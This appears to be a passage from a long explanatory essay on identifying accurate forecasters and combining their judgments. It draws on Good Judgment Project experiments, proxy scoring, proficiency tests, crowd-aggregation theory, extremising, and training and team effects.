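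People who made small updates scored higher on reasoning tests, while frequent updaters knew more about politics, were more open-minded and looked up more information. Superforecasters made small, frequent updates, averaging 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per update, though they were working in elite teams by then.

None of this proves that changing someone's updating habits would make her more accurate. A person who enjoys politics may know more, check the news more often and forecast better because of that interest. The best evidence of a causal effect comes from the project's training experiment. The researchers reported in Scientific American that people randomly assigned to an hour of training later made smaller, more frequent updates and forecast more accurately than the control group. But the training taught several skills, so something other than updating may have improved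 their accuracy. If an employer rewards people for updating, some will probably make trivial changes.

### Ranking the signs of skill

Correlations from different studies are hard to compare, partly because longer records are more reliable. Atanasov and Himmelstein dealt with this by testing many predictors on the same 515 forecasters, again using one half of each person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half. They sorted the predictors into five families.

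| Family | Measure | Correlation with Brier score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| Agreement with other forecasters | Distance from the consensus, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| | Distance from the consensus, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Behaviour | Size of updates | 0.45 |
| | Updating frequency | −0.32 |
| Psychological tests | Intelligence | −0.27 |
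| | Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | −0.10 |
| | Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 10% of forecasters with the best past accuracy should be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average on new questions. The 10% who update their forecasts in the smallest steps should be about 0.8 standard deviations better, and the 10% with the highest intelligence scores about 0.5.

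Atanasov and Himmelstein then asked which measures are worth combining when no outcomes are known yet. They used a regression method that drops predictors that add too little. It gave the most weight to agreement with the consensus, followed by first forecasts close to 0% or 100%, and then updating habits. It gave intelligence a small weight and dropped knowledge, open-mindedness, education and self-rated expertise.

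People who made bold first forecasts were more accurate. They were better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their calibration was not significantly worse. Atanasov and Himmelstein caution that boldness might have added little or nothing if their consensus forecasts had been bolder.

### Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

Comparing people with the consensus works because a crowd's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members. Researchers can therefore use it as a stand-in for the outcome. They call the result a proxy score. On the 0 to 2 scale it is

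2(p − c)²,

where p is the person's forecast and c is the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 80%, Dana says 75% and Eli says 30%. Dana's proxy score is 0.005 and Eli's is 0.50, so Dana looks far better, and nobody has had to wait for the event.

The consensus doesn't have to be exactly right to rank forecasters correctly. Let q be the probability the evidence supports, and suppose the consensus differs from q by a random error e that averages zero and is unrelated to the person's forecast. Over many questions, the average of (p − c)² is then the average of (p − q)² plus the average of e². The second term is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change the ranking.

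A shared bias is much more damaging. If the evidence really supports 75%, Dana's expected Brier score is 0.375 and Eli's is 0.78, and the proxy ranks them correctly. But suppose the crowd has misread the situation and the evidence supports only 30%. Eli's expected Brier score is now 0.42 and Dana's is 0.825, yet the proxy scores haven't changed. The method penalises Eli for seeing something everyone else missed. If the crowd makes the same mistake on many questions, adding more questions won't help.

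Proxy scores may be more useful when an organisation mainly wants to exclude weak forecasters. In one study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, 175 people forecast 11 events, and proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor performers than strong ones. In an earlier test, researchers compared pairs of forecasters using proxy scores from 30 questions. The person with the better score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

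Knowing about proxy scores also changes forecasters' incentives. Reciprocal scoring makes the incentive explicit by asking each forecaster to predict the consensus of another group, usually one with a good record, and scoring her by how close she gets. If she believes an event is 30% likely but expects the other group to say 70%, she should report 70%. The organiser then learns what she thinks well-informed people believe, but not why she disagrees with them.

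Judging forecasters by how well they predict their peers' answers is most attractive for questions that may take decades to resolve. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about whether and when computers might become capable of subjective experience. They also asked participants to predict their peers' answers, and examined how accuracy at this task related to participants' own forecasts. They acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who consider such computers especially important. A participant could therefore predict the group's answers very well and still share its bias.

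### Clues in written explanations

Many tournaments ask people to explain their forecasts, and researchers have looked for features of these explanations that predict accuracy (summarised by Atanasov and Himmelstein). Karvetski and colleagues (2021) analysed explanations from two sets of tournaments and compared each forecast with the consensus at the time. References to a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, were among the best signs of accuracy. For example, a forecaster estimating whether a president will lose office this year might start with how often presidents in similar countries have done so. This frequency is called the base rate.

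Explanations that referred to comparison classes tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, with correlations with error of −0.18 in the first set and −0.32 in the second. The same was true of explanations that weighed opposing considerations (−0.20 and −0.28) and, less strongly, of longer explanations (−0.12 and −0.22). People who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate, perhaps because they imagined how events might unfold instead of checking how similar cases had turned out.

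Zong and colleagues (2020) found a similar contrast between the past and the future on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Accurate forecasters there also used more numbers and expressed more uncertainty, while strongly positive or negative language went with worse forecasts. In forecasts of company earnings, the results for past and future held, but expressing uncertainty went with lower accuracy. An organisation therefore can't rely on a cautious tone as a sign of accuracy in every field.

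Kokotajlo describes a study in which trained Good Judgment forecasters labelled the principles they had used in their explanations. Comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive relationship to accuracy. He suggests this may simply be because questions with a good comparison class are easier. Forecasters who mention base rates might then look skilled because they mention them on easier questions.

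### Short tests of forecasting skill

Several researchers have tried to design tests specifically to identify accurate forecasters. Some measure whether people's probabilities are consistent with each other. A person who gives a flood a 30% chance and a flood with deaths a 40% chance has made a logical mistake, because every flood with deaths is also a flood. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an 18-question test of this kind correlated at −0.50 with Brier scores, and a 9-question version at −0.39. Those correlations are stronger than those for most intelligence tests, but the Brier scores came from only 11 forecasting questions.

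*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute paper led by Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour test of how well people use base rates and revise probabilities in light of evidence. Both abilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

The test also includes real forecasting questions about quantities. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain that people answer each question with five increasing values, which show how likely they think various results are. For a future oil price, for example, a forecaster would give a middle estimate, with lower and higher values around it to show her uncertainty. One answer therefore contains more information than a single probability.

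According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. Even a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only about 0.86 (the square root of 0.74) with half of a Good Judgment forecaster's record, because luck also affects the record. The 75% figure therefore probably depends on a less noisy measure of accuracy or a correction for luck, and employers are unlikely to match it when they compare test results with a short record.

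The top 20% of people who took the test were about as accurate as known superforecasters, and two-thirds of these superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. An organisation that hired only from the top quarter would therefore have rejected about a third of these superforecasters. That may be acceptable if it has many applicants, but the test is better for making a shortlist than for ruling out someone with a good forecasting record.

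Tailoring the tests to each person can also save time. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes a method that uses item response models to decide which tests each person should take and how many. A test that almost everyone passes can't separate good forecasters from excellent ones. For example, people answered the Good Judgment Project's three numeracy questions correctly about 90% of the time, so the weak correlation between their scores and forecasting error (−0.09) doesn't show how much numeracy matters.

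### Subject experts and generalists

Knowledge helps with some questions. Mellers and colleagues give the example of whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Someone who read that most members were in favour might expect a quick vote, but someone who understood the institution would know that permanent members of the Security Council can delay one.

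Credentials, however, are a poor guide to who has useful knowledge. In the Good Judgment Project, people with advanced degrees were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who considered themselves experts on a question. The same people kept claiming expertise, with a correlation of 0.97 between their self-ratings on the two halves of their questions.

The evidence from other fields is thinner but similar. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of clinical trials in which doctors who had worked on a trial were slightly worse than outside observers at predicting its results, though the difference could have been due to chance. Scientists with more citations were no more accurate in that study and only slightly more accurate in another.

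Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* offers one explanation. He divided his specialists into hedgehogs, who try to explain most events with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and doubt that politics follows simple laws. A hedgehog who believes that economic interests drive all wars can find a confident answer to almost any question about war. Foxes were better calibrated, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 between fox-like thinking and calibration. Specialists in demand with governments, businesses and the media tended to be more overconfident.

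The famous distinction between foxes and hedgehogs has been only weakly related to accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Mellers and colleagues asked participants to place themselves between the two types and found a correlation of only 0.09 with Brier scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein used a ten-question scale and found 0.08. Hedgehogs were slightly less accurate in both studies, but neither result was statistically significant. The project never selected its superforecasters for being foxes, although one popular account says it did.

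These results don't refute Tetlock's original finding, because he studied specialists and measured calibration, while the later studies measured the overall accuracy of volunteers, most of whom had no big theory of world politics to defend. People who know the research may also describe themselves as foxes because it sounds better. The correlation for actively open-minded thinking, which researchers often count as a success, was 0.10 in both studies. That is too close to the result for foxes to treat one trait as established and the other as discredited.

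Some forecasting skill also seems to carry over between subjects. In Tetlock's data, specialists who were well calibrated in their own field tended to be well calibrated outside it, with a correlation of 0.39. That is a good reason to test an expert's forecasting separately from her knowledge, but not to replace experts with generalists. Nearly all the tournament evidence concerns geopolitics and economics, where an educated volunteer can learn a lot from the news. Specialists may have a larger advantage in technical fields with little public information.

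### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about generalists is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. The source, which Kokotajlo quotes, is a seminar transcript in which a speaker said that the Good Judgment Project had outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community "by 25 or 30 percent". In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

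The remark compares two systems that differed both in their members and in how they combined forecasts. The project used a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and frequent updates, whereas the analysts' forecast was a market price. The project could have won because it had better forecasters or because it combined their forecasts better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* makes the same objection and attributes part of the gap to the method of combining forecasts.

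The rest of the remark supports this objection, because the speaker added that superforecasters were beating the project's own public prediction market by about the same margin. If the superforecasters also produced the winning forecasts in the comparison with the analysts, the public market and the analysts' market must have been about equally accurate. Volunteers without secret information would then have matched the analysts when both groups used a market, which is impressive but much less than a 30% advantage.

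Analysts also work in conditions that make it hard to learn forecasting. Mellers and colleagues point out that analysts often express predictions in vague words, so they seldom find out how accurate they were. Their superiors may blame them for missing a threat one year and for raising a false alarm the next, which encourages them to correct the latest mistake instead of improving their overall accuracy. A fair test would give analysts and superforecasters the same questions, training and scoring, and compare equal numbers of each. The seminar remark doesn't describe such a test, so it can't show that a superforecaster would beat an analyst under the same conditions.

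## When a group should beat its members, in theory

Two equally skilled groups can differ in accuracy because they combine their members' forecasts differently. The simplest method is averaging, which works because one person's overestimate partly cancels another's underestimate. Jack Soll of Duke University demonstrates this by asking his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the correct answer is $69, and a single guess is wrong by $45 on average. Averaging two guesses reduces the error to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30.

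The gain from each extra person shrinks, and how soon it runs out depends on how far people make the same mistakes. For a probability forecast, the error is the gap between the forecast and the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance s², any two people's errors have correlation r, and everyone shares a constant bias b. The expected squared error of their average is

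b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The second part is the sum of the variances and covariances of all the errors, divided by n². The sum includes n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each.

The term s²(1 − r)/n comes from mistakes that people make separately, and it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The term s²r comes from mistakes they make together on a particular question, perhaps because they all read the same misleading report. The term b² comes from a habit the whole group shares on every question, such as overestimating how often governments fall. Adding people whose errors are just as correlated reduces neither s²r nor b².

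If the correlation between forecasters' errors (r) is 0.2, twelve forecasters are worth only 3.75 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this loss in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low".

The average of a group's judgments can easily beat one person's judgment. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a lower expected squared error than a randomly chosen member, and finds that most crowds should meet this standard. It is much harder for a group that has talked to beat an equally large group that hasn't.

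### How every member can improve while the average gets worse

Suppose twelve forecasters working separately each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors and no shared bias. Discussion then reduces each person's error variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.5.

| | Error variance of one member | Error variance of the average of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 1.00 | 0.27 |
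| After discussion | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The first column shows that a team forecaster's error variance is 30% lower than an independent forecaster's. The second shows that the error variance of the team's aggregate forecast is about 42% higher than that of an aggregate forecast from the same number of independent people.

The example makes everyone equally skilled, so neither column shows how the group compares with its best member. If earlier questions had identified someone with a variance of 0.3, she would beat the team's average but not the average of the independent forecasts.

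The result depends on how much the correlation rises. With a variance of 0.7, the team's average would still be more accurate if the correlation stayed below about 0.32. It could also be more accurate if discussion corrected a shared bias. If all the forecasters started with a bias of 0.4 and discussion removed it from the team's forecasts, the independent forecasters' average would have an expected squared error of 0.43, compared with the team's 0.38.

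*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) models people revising their estimates after seeing other people's. If herding outweighs the influence of the more accurate members, the group's average estimate gets worse, though individuals still improve in many of these cases. Deferring heavily to the most accurate member can also reduce accuracy, because her estimate may be less accurate than the group's average.

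One source of correlation is shared evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, a study of AI forecasters, treat each forecaster's error as a mixture of a part from evidence everyone has seen and a part from evidence only she has seen. If the two parts vary equally and the shared part has weight w, then

r = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²).

The correlation is 0.2 when shared evidence has a weight of one third in the mixture, and 0.5 when it has a weight of one half. The correlation in the example would therefore rise by the same amount as if that weight increased from one third to one half.

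Splitting people into small groups that don't communicate with each other can limit the rise in correlation. Suppose the twelve forecasters talk in four groups of three. If their variances still fall to 0.7, and the correlation rises to 0.5 within groups but stays at 0.2 between them, the overall average has a variance of 0.22, compared with 0.27 if they don't talk. Three people may not learn as much from each other as twelve would, but *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) says that averaging the conclusions of small groups has outperformed averaging independent estimates.

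### What discussion can add and destroy

Discussion can bring out facts that only one person knows and correct plain errors, such as misreading a question's deadline. Having to defend their forecasts may also motivate people to check the news more carefully. But some may leave the work to their teammates, and others may drop a well-founded minority view to avoid an argument.

*You All Need to Hear This* (2026) extends the theory of group voting to people who exchange evidence before they decide. In its simulations, the benefit of this exchange depends on how people acquire their evidence and how varied it is at the start. *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* (Hastie, Burrows and Xia, 2016) notes that, in idealised examples, sharing information should sometimes make groups more accurate, but that most tests have found no dramatic advantage. Differences in how people acquire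 evidence and how varied it is may help explain this gap.

Another explanation is that groups spend much of their time on what everyone already knows, which psychologists call shared-information bias. Suppose three analysts are forecasting whether a government will fall. All three know that its budget has passed and its poll ratings are up, which both suggest it will survive. Each also knows one fact the others don't, which suggests it will fall. One has heard that a minister is about to resign, another that a coalition partner is talking to the opposition, and the third that party donors are withdrawing their money. If the facts are equally important, each analyst has two reasons to expect survival and one to expect collapse, so all three predict survival, and averaging their forecasts gives the same result. If they pooled what they knew, they would have three reasons to expect collapse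 and only two to expect survival.

Discussion can help most in a case like this, but the useful facts are also the least likely to come up. If each analyst has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact all three know comes up 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact only one knows. All three private facts come up only 6% of the time. The analysts' initial agreement makes this worse, because it gives them little reason to keep talking.

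A group can also lose private information when its members announce their views in turn. *The hybrid confirmation tree* identifies sequential decisions as especially vulnerable to early opinions. Suppose an urn contains either two-thirds blue balls or two-thirds red ones. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce whether they think the urn is mostly blue or mostly red. The first two draw blue and say "blue". The third draws red, but two blue draws outweigh one red, so she says "blue" too. She would have said "blue" whatever she drew, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer, and everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

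If people follow their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of them settles on the wrong urn 20% of the time, and adding more people doesn't help. A majority vote among 101 people who guessed separately would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. An organiser can prevent the cascade by having everyone write down a forecast before hearing anyone else's. This also keeps the average of the independent forecasts available for comparison.

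### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

Some groups vote on an answer instead of averaging probabilities. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, their votes are independent, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101.

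If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups are less accurate by the same calculation. A majority vote is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and only 2% of the time with 101.

A group's majority vote can be less accurate than one member's answer, even when each member does better than chance overall. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones, and there are equally many of each. One person alone is right 60% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 50% of the time.

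Correlation between votes limits how much accuracy a group gains by adding members. Suppose that on a fifth of questions everyone follows the same news report, which is right 60% of the time, and on the rest they vote independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The correlation between any two votes is then 0.2. A majority of 101 is right 90% of the time, compared with 98% if all votes were independent, and no group, however large, can exceed 92%.

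Shared errors do the most harm when one person is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) considers two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. Both are wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if their errors always coincide. When a single mistake is enough to cause damage, shared errors do less harm than independent ones, because at least one judgment is wrong 20% of the time if the errors coincide and 36% of the time if they are independent.

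### Why averages may need extremising

Averaging probabilities can waste information if people have seen different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip, and the average of their forecasts is also 2/3. That is the correct combined forecast if they saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the correct forecast is 3/4.

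Extremising corrects this by moving the average towards 0 or 1. One method converts the average probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and raises the odds to a power greater than 1. Moving the forecast from 2/3 to 3/4 changes the odds from 2 to 3, which requires a power of about 1.58. If ten experts had each seen a different flip land heads, the correct forecast would be 11/12 and the power about 3.5.

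If the two experts tell each other what they saw, each forecasts 3/4. Their average is also 3/4 and needs no correction. Applying the same power of 1.58 would raise it to 85%, which is overconfident. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) also concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. The formula an organisation uses for independent forecasters could therefore make a team's forecast worse.

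Exchanging numbers alone can add information about the outcome, although Li and colleagues argue that it can't. In the coin example, an expert who knows that her colleague saw a different flip can work out from the colleague's forecast of 2/3 that that flip landed heads. Forecasters of real events rarely know how their colleagues' evidence differs from their own, so they usually need to exchange reasons as well.

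Extremising is also risky for independent forecasters. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) presents a model in which a common type of average is more likely than not to need extremising if people have different amounts of information, but extremising still makes the forecast worse on some questions. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that as people share more information, the right amount of extremising falls and moving the average towards the middle is more often correct.

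That paper also recommends accounting for the probability people would have given before seeing any evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and two experts with separate evidence each raise their forecasts to 20%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the event is going to happen and when it isn't, combining them gives 54%. A formula that pushes every forecast below 50% towards zero would instead lower the average from 20%.

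### Averaging everyone or a skilled few

Leaving out the weaker forecasters also loses some of the benefit of averaging. The average of four people chosen at random from the twelve independent forecasters above would have an error variance of 0.40, compared with 0.27 for all twelve. If the correlation stays at 0.2, the four must have individual variances below about 0.67 to beat the full group. An organisation therefore has to find people whose error variance is at least a third lower than average, and it needs records long enough to tell skill from luck.

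Relying on one star forecaster is riskier. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an early version of a study published in 2014, gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate economist on a Wall Street Journal panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, he ranked 34th for his forecasts of economic growth and 32nd for those of inflation.

The researchers tested several strategies on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and on about 28,000 professional forecasts of six American economic indicators. They ranked people by earlier accuracy and measured each strategy's error relative to the average person's.

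| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Use the person with the best record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average the top few (mean result for groups of 2 to 10) | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Averaging a few top-ranked people was clearly better than relying on the best one. It was also slightly better than averaging everyone, but not significantly so across all group sizes. The top seven in the laboratory data and the top six in the economic data did significantly better than the full average. When the researchers ranked people on only the previous question, no small group in the laboratory data beat the full average.

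Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured each person's contribution by comparing the accuracy of the group's average with and without that person's forecasts. They then dropped anyone who made the average less accurate. The data were forecasts of 104 events on a public website by 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. The simple average's score, converted to the 0 to 2 Brier scale, was 0.325. Averaging only the 220 people with positive contributions gave 0.271, and also weighting them by contribution gave 0.235, about 28% better than the simple average. The contribution weights also beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events.

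Weighting the same volunteers by their past scores gave 0.453, much worse than weighting them equally. This may be partly because raw scores favour people who choose easy questions, whereas the contribution measure compares each person with others on the same question.

Budescu and Chen also analysed professional forecasts of European inflation and growth. For inflation, averaging the six best contributors worked best. It was about 11% more accurate than averaging everyone, while averaging fewer than three was less accurate. Budescu and Chen chose the group size after seeing the results, so the 11% is probably optimistic. For growth, the contributors showed little skill. Neither the full group nor the best contributors did better than giving every range of outcomes an equal chance.

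These results suggest using a select group when the pool is large, people differ widely in skill and their records cover many comparable questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) recommends small, select crowds and finds prediction markets and polls equally good at identifying elite forecasters. Averaging everyone is safer when records are short, skill is similar or conditions are changing. It also works better when forecasts often fall on both sides of the truth, because their errors are then more likely to cancel.

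### Can diversity beat ability?

Selecting the most accurate people can produce a group whose members make the same mistakes. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their model, people search for the highest value among points on a circle, each using a few fixed step lengths. When one person gets stuck, another continues from the same point. The best individuals use similar steps and get stuck in the same places, while a random group has more varied steps with which to find a higher value.

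The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem almost guarantee its conclusion, and that the simulated groups benefited from randomness rather than diversity. Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that the most able group could win if the values changed more smoothly from point to point, so that a method that worked in one place was likely to work elsewhere. The model is also difficult to apply to forecasting because its problem solvers can see at once whether a new point is higher, whereas forecasters can't check a teammate's suggestion until the event happens or the deadline passes.

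A simpler case for diversity comes from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts.

More disagreement therefore makes the average more accurate only if the members are no less accurate individually, and often they are less accurate. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that the group error of American professional economic forecasters tended to be larger when their forecasts varied more. A likely reason is that hard questions increase both disagreement and individual errors. Disagreement alone is therefore no sign of an accurate group, though the finding doesn't show that a more varied panel would do worse on the same question.

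The balance between accuracy and diversity also depends on group size. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, which Page later wrote with P. J. Lamberson, concludes that small groups should have a majority of the most accurate type of forecaster, while large groups should consist mainly of the type whose errors are least correlated with each other. Suppose specialists' errors have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, while generalists' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1. The average forecast of three specialists has an error variance of 0.37, compared with 0.40 for three generalists. With thirty people, the figures are 0.31 for specialists and 0.13 for generalists.

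A less accurate person can therefore be a better addition than another specialist. The average of five of these specialists' forecasts has an error variance of 0.34, and adding a sixth specialist would reduce it only to 0.33. Adding a generalist instead would reduce it to 0.26 if her errors were unrelated to theirs. But if her errors had the same 0.6 correlation with theirs, perhaps because she relied on the same reports, adding her would raise the variance to 0.38.

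## Randomised tournament experiments with training and teams

The Good Judgment Project assigned its forecasters at random rather than letting them choose whether to join a team. People who choose to join a team may already be keener than people who prefer to work alone, so comparing the two would be a poor test of teamwork. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported how training and teamwork affected accuracy in the first two seasons.

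In the first season, the project divided 1,593 people among nine groups, one for each combination of training and way of working. People received probability training, scenario training or no training. Independent forecasters worked alone, as did crowd-belief forecasters, who could also see how other people's forecasts were distributed. Team forecasters could discuss the questions on a website. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets, and the project reported their results separately.

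The second season's experiment kept only two training conditions, probability training and no training, and forecasters in each worked either alone or in a team. Each of the four groups had slightly more than 200 people. The 60 best forecasters from the first season moved to the elite teams described earlier, five from each condition, including the markets, so no condition lost more of its top people than another.

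The second season was only partly a new experiment, because 86% of participants were returning and many stayed in the same condition. Some people in that season's untrained group had taken scenario training the year before, which probably made training look less effective than it was. Few people dropped out in either season (7% and 3%).

Mellers and colleagues give the maximum team size as 25 in the first season and 15 in the second. In their 2015 analysis of the same tournament, they describe teams of about 15.

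### Accuracy in each condition

The table shows average Brier scores, on a scale of 0 to 2 where lower is better, for forecasts made at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Season | Way of working | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
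| 1 | Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | Crowd-belief | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Crowd-belief | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 | Crowd-belief | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1 | Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 1 | Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Alone | None | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Alone | Probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
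| 2 | Team | None | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Team | Probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Elite team | Selected forecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Ordinary team members did better than people working alone at every stage and with every kind of training. In the first season, the figures averaged 0.37 for people working alone and 0.30 for team members, a difference of about 17%. In the second season, the difference was about 20%.

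The advantage grew as the deadline approached. In the first season, team members' scores were about 10% lower than solo forecasters' scores in the first week and 27% lower in the last. In the second season, the difference grew from 11% to 36%. Sharing news could explain this, because when one member posts an important article, teammates who would have missed it can update their forecasts.

The scores in the table aren't adjusted for which questions people chose to answer, and team members attempted fewer questions. However, teams and training also improved accuracy in the main analysis, which standardised scores within each question. Both effects remained after the researchers adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated.

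The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the team effect, because they treat every forecaster as a separate observation even though teammates influence each other. With about 530 people in teams of up to 25, there may have been as few as 22 teams in the first season. If teammates' scores had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of team members' average score would be about 50% larger than estimated. That wouldn't overturn the result, since the difference between team members and crowd-belief forecasters was more than five times its estimated standard error.

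Mellers and colleagues found that working in a team had a correlation of −0.30 with standardised Brier scores, and training had a correlation of −0.17. If half the people were in teams and scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen team member would beat a randomly chosen person working alone about 67% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a trained forecaster would beat an untrained one about 60% of the time. Both interventions helped, but many people working alone still forecast better than many team members.

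In the second season, untrained people working alone were much less accurate than everyone else, and training improved accuracy less for people who worked in teams. An organisation that combines training and teamwork therefore shouldn't expect the full benefit of each.

### How much comes from seeing other people's forecasts

Crowd-belief forecasters saw other people's forecasts but not their reasons, so their results show how much the numbers alone can help. Their scores in the table average 0.34, compared with 0.37 for independent forecasters and 0.30 for team members. On standardised scores, the improvement from working alone to seeing the crowd's forecasts was probably about as large as the improvement from there to working in a team, since the two differences had similar test statistics.

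An organisation can get this part of the benefit without a team by averaging independent forecasts. The additional gain from teams could come from facts and arguments that a display of numbers can't provide.

Team members could also share a reasonable view that turned out to be wrong. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea between September and December 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such events had happened in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer.

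Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, respectively, would have produced those scores. The result shows how a team's members can all be confident in the same wrong outcome, but one surprising event is no evidence that teams forecast worse in general.

### What an hour of training can do

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four seasons of the training experiment. The training was interactive and included questions to check understanding. It took about 45 minutes in the first season and never more than an hour.

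In the first season, probability training taught five principles:

- compare the event with similar past cases;
- look at historical trends;
- average several estimates;
- use mathematical models where they exist;
- watch for predictable biases, such as overconfidence.

Scenario training resembled methods intelligence agencies already used. It taught people to question their assumptions, identify what might cause an event, and consider the best and worst plausible outcomes. It also covered basic consistency, such as making sure the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to more than 100%.

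The project combined the two courses in the second season. For the third, it added advice on updating, reviewing past forecasts and choosing questions. It also added a political section, which covered powerful individuals, the rules of institutions, other perspectives and unlikely shocks.

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a season. The averages below are standardised Brier scores, so negative numbers are better.

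| Season | Trained | Untrained | Reported improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | −0.05 | 0.07 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | −0.06 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 6% |

The paper reports a 7% improvement from training in the fourth season. The averages printed beside that figure, −0.01 for trained people and −0.08 for the control group, would mean that the control group did better, so the paper has probably swapped them. In the first three seasons, the groups differed by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect for an hour of training.

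The benefit of training lasted a whole season, about nine months. Trained people were more accurate than the control group both early and late in each year. It is harder to tell whether the effect would last several years without a refresher, because the project gave training at the start of each season, kept returning participants in the same condition, and let people reread the material at any time.

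Previous participation didn't significantly improve people's scores, whether or not they had been trained. Feedback and repetition alone may therefore be a slow way to learn forecasting, at least when people wait months for most results.

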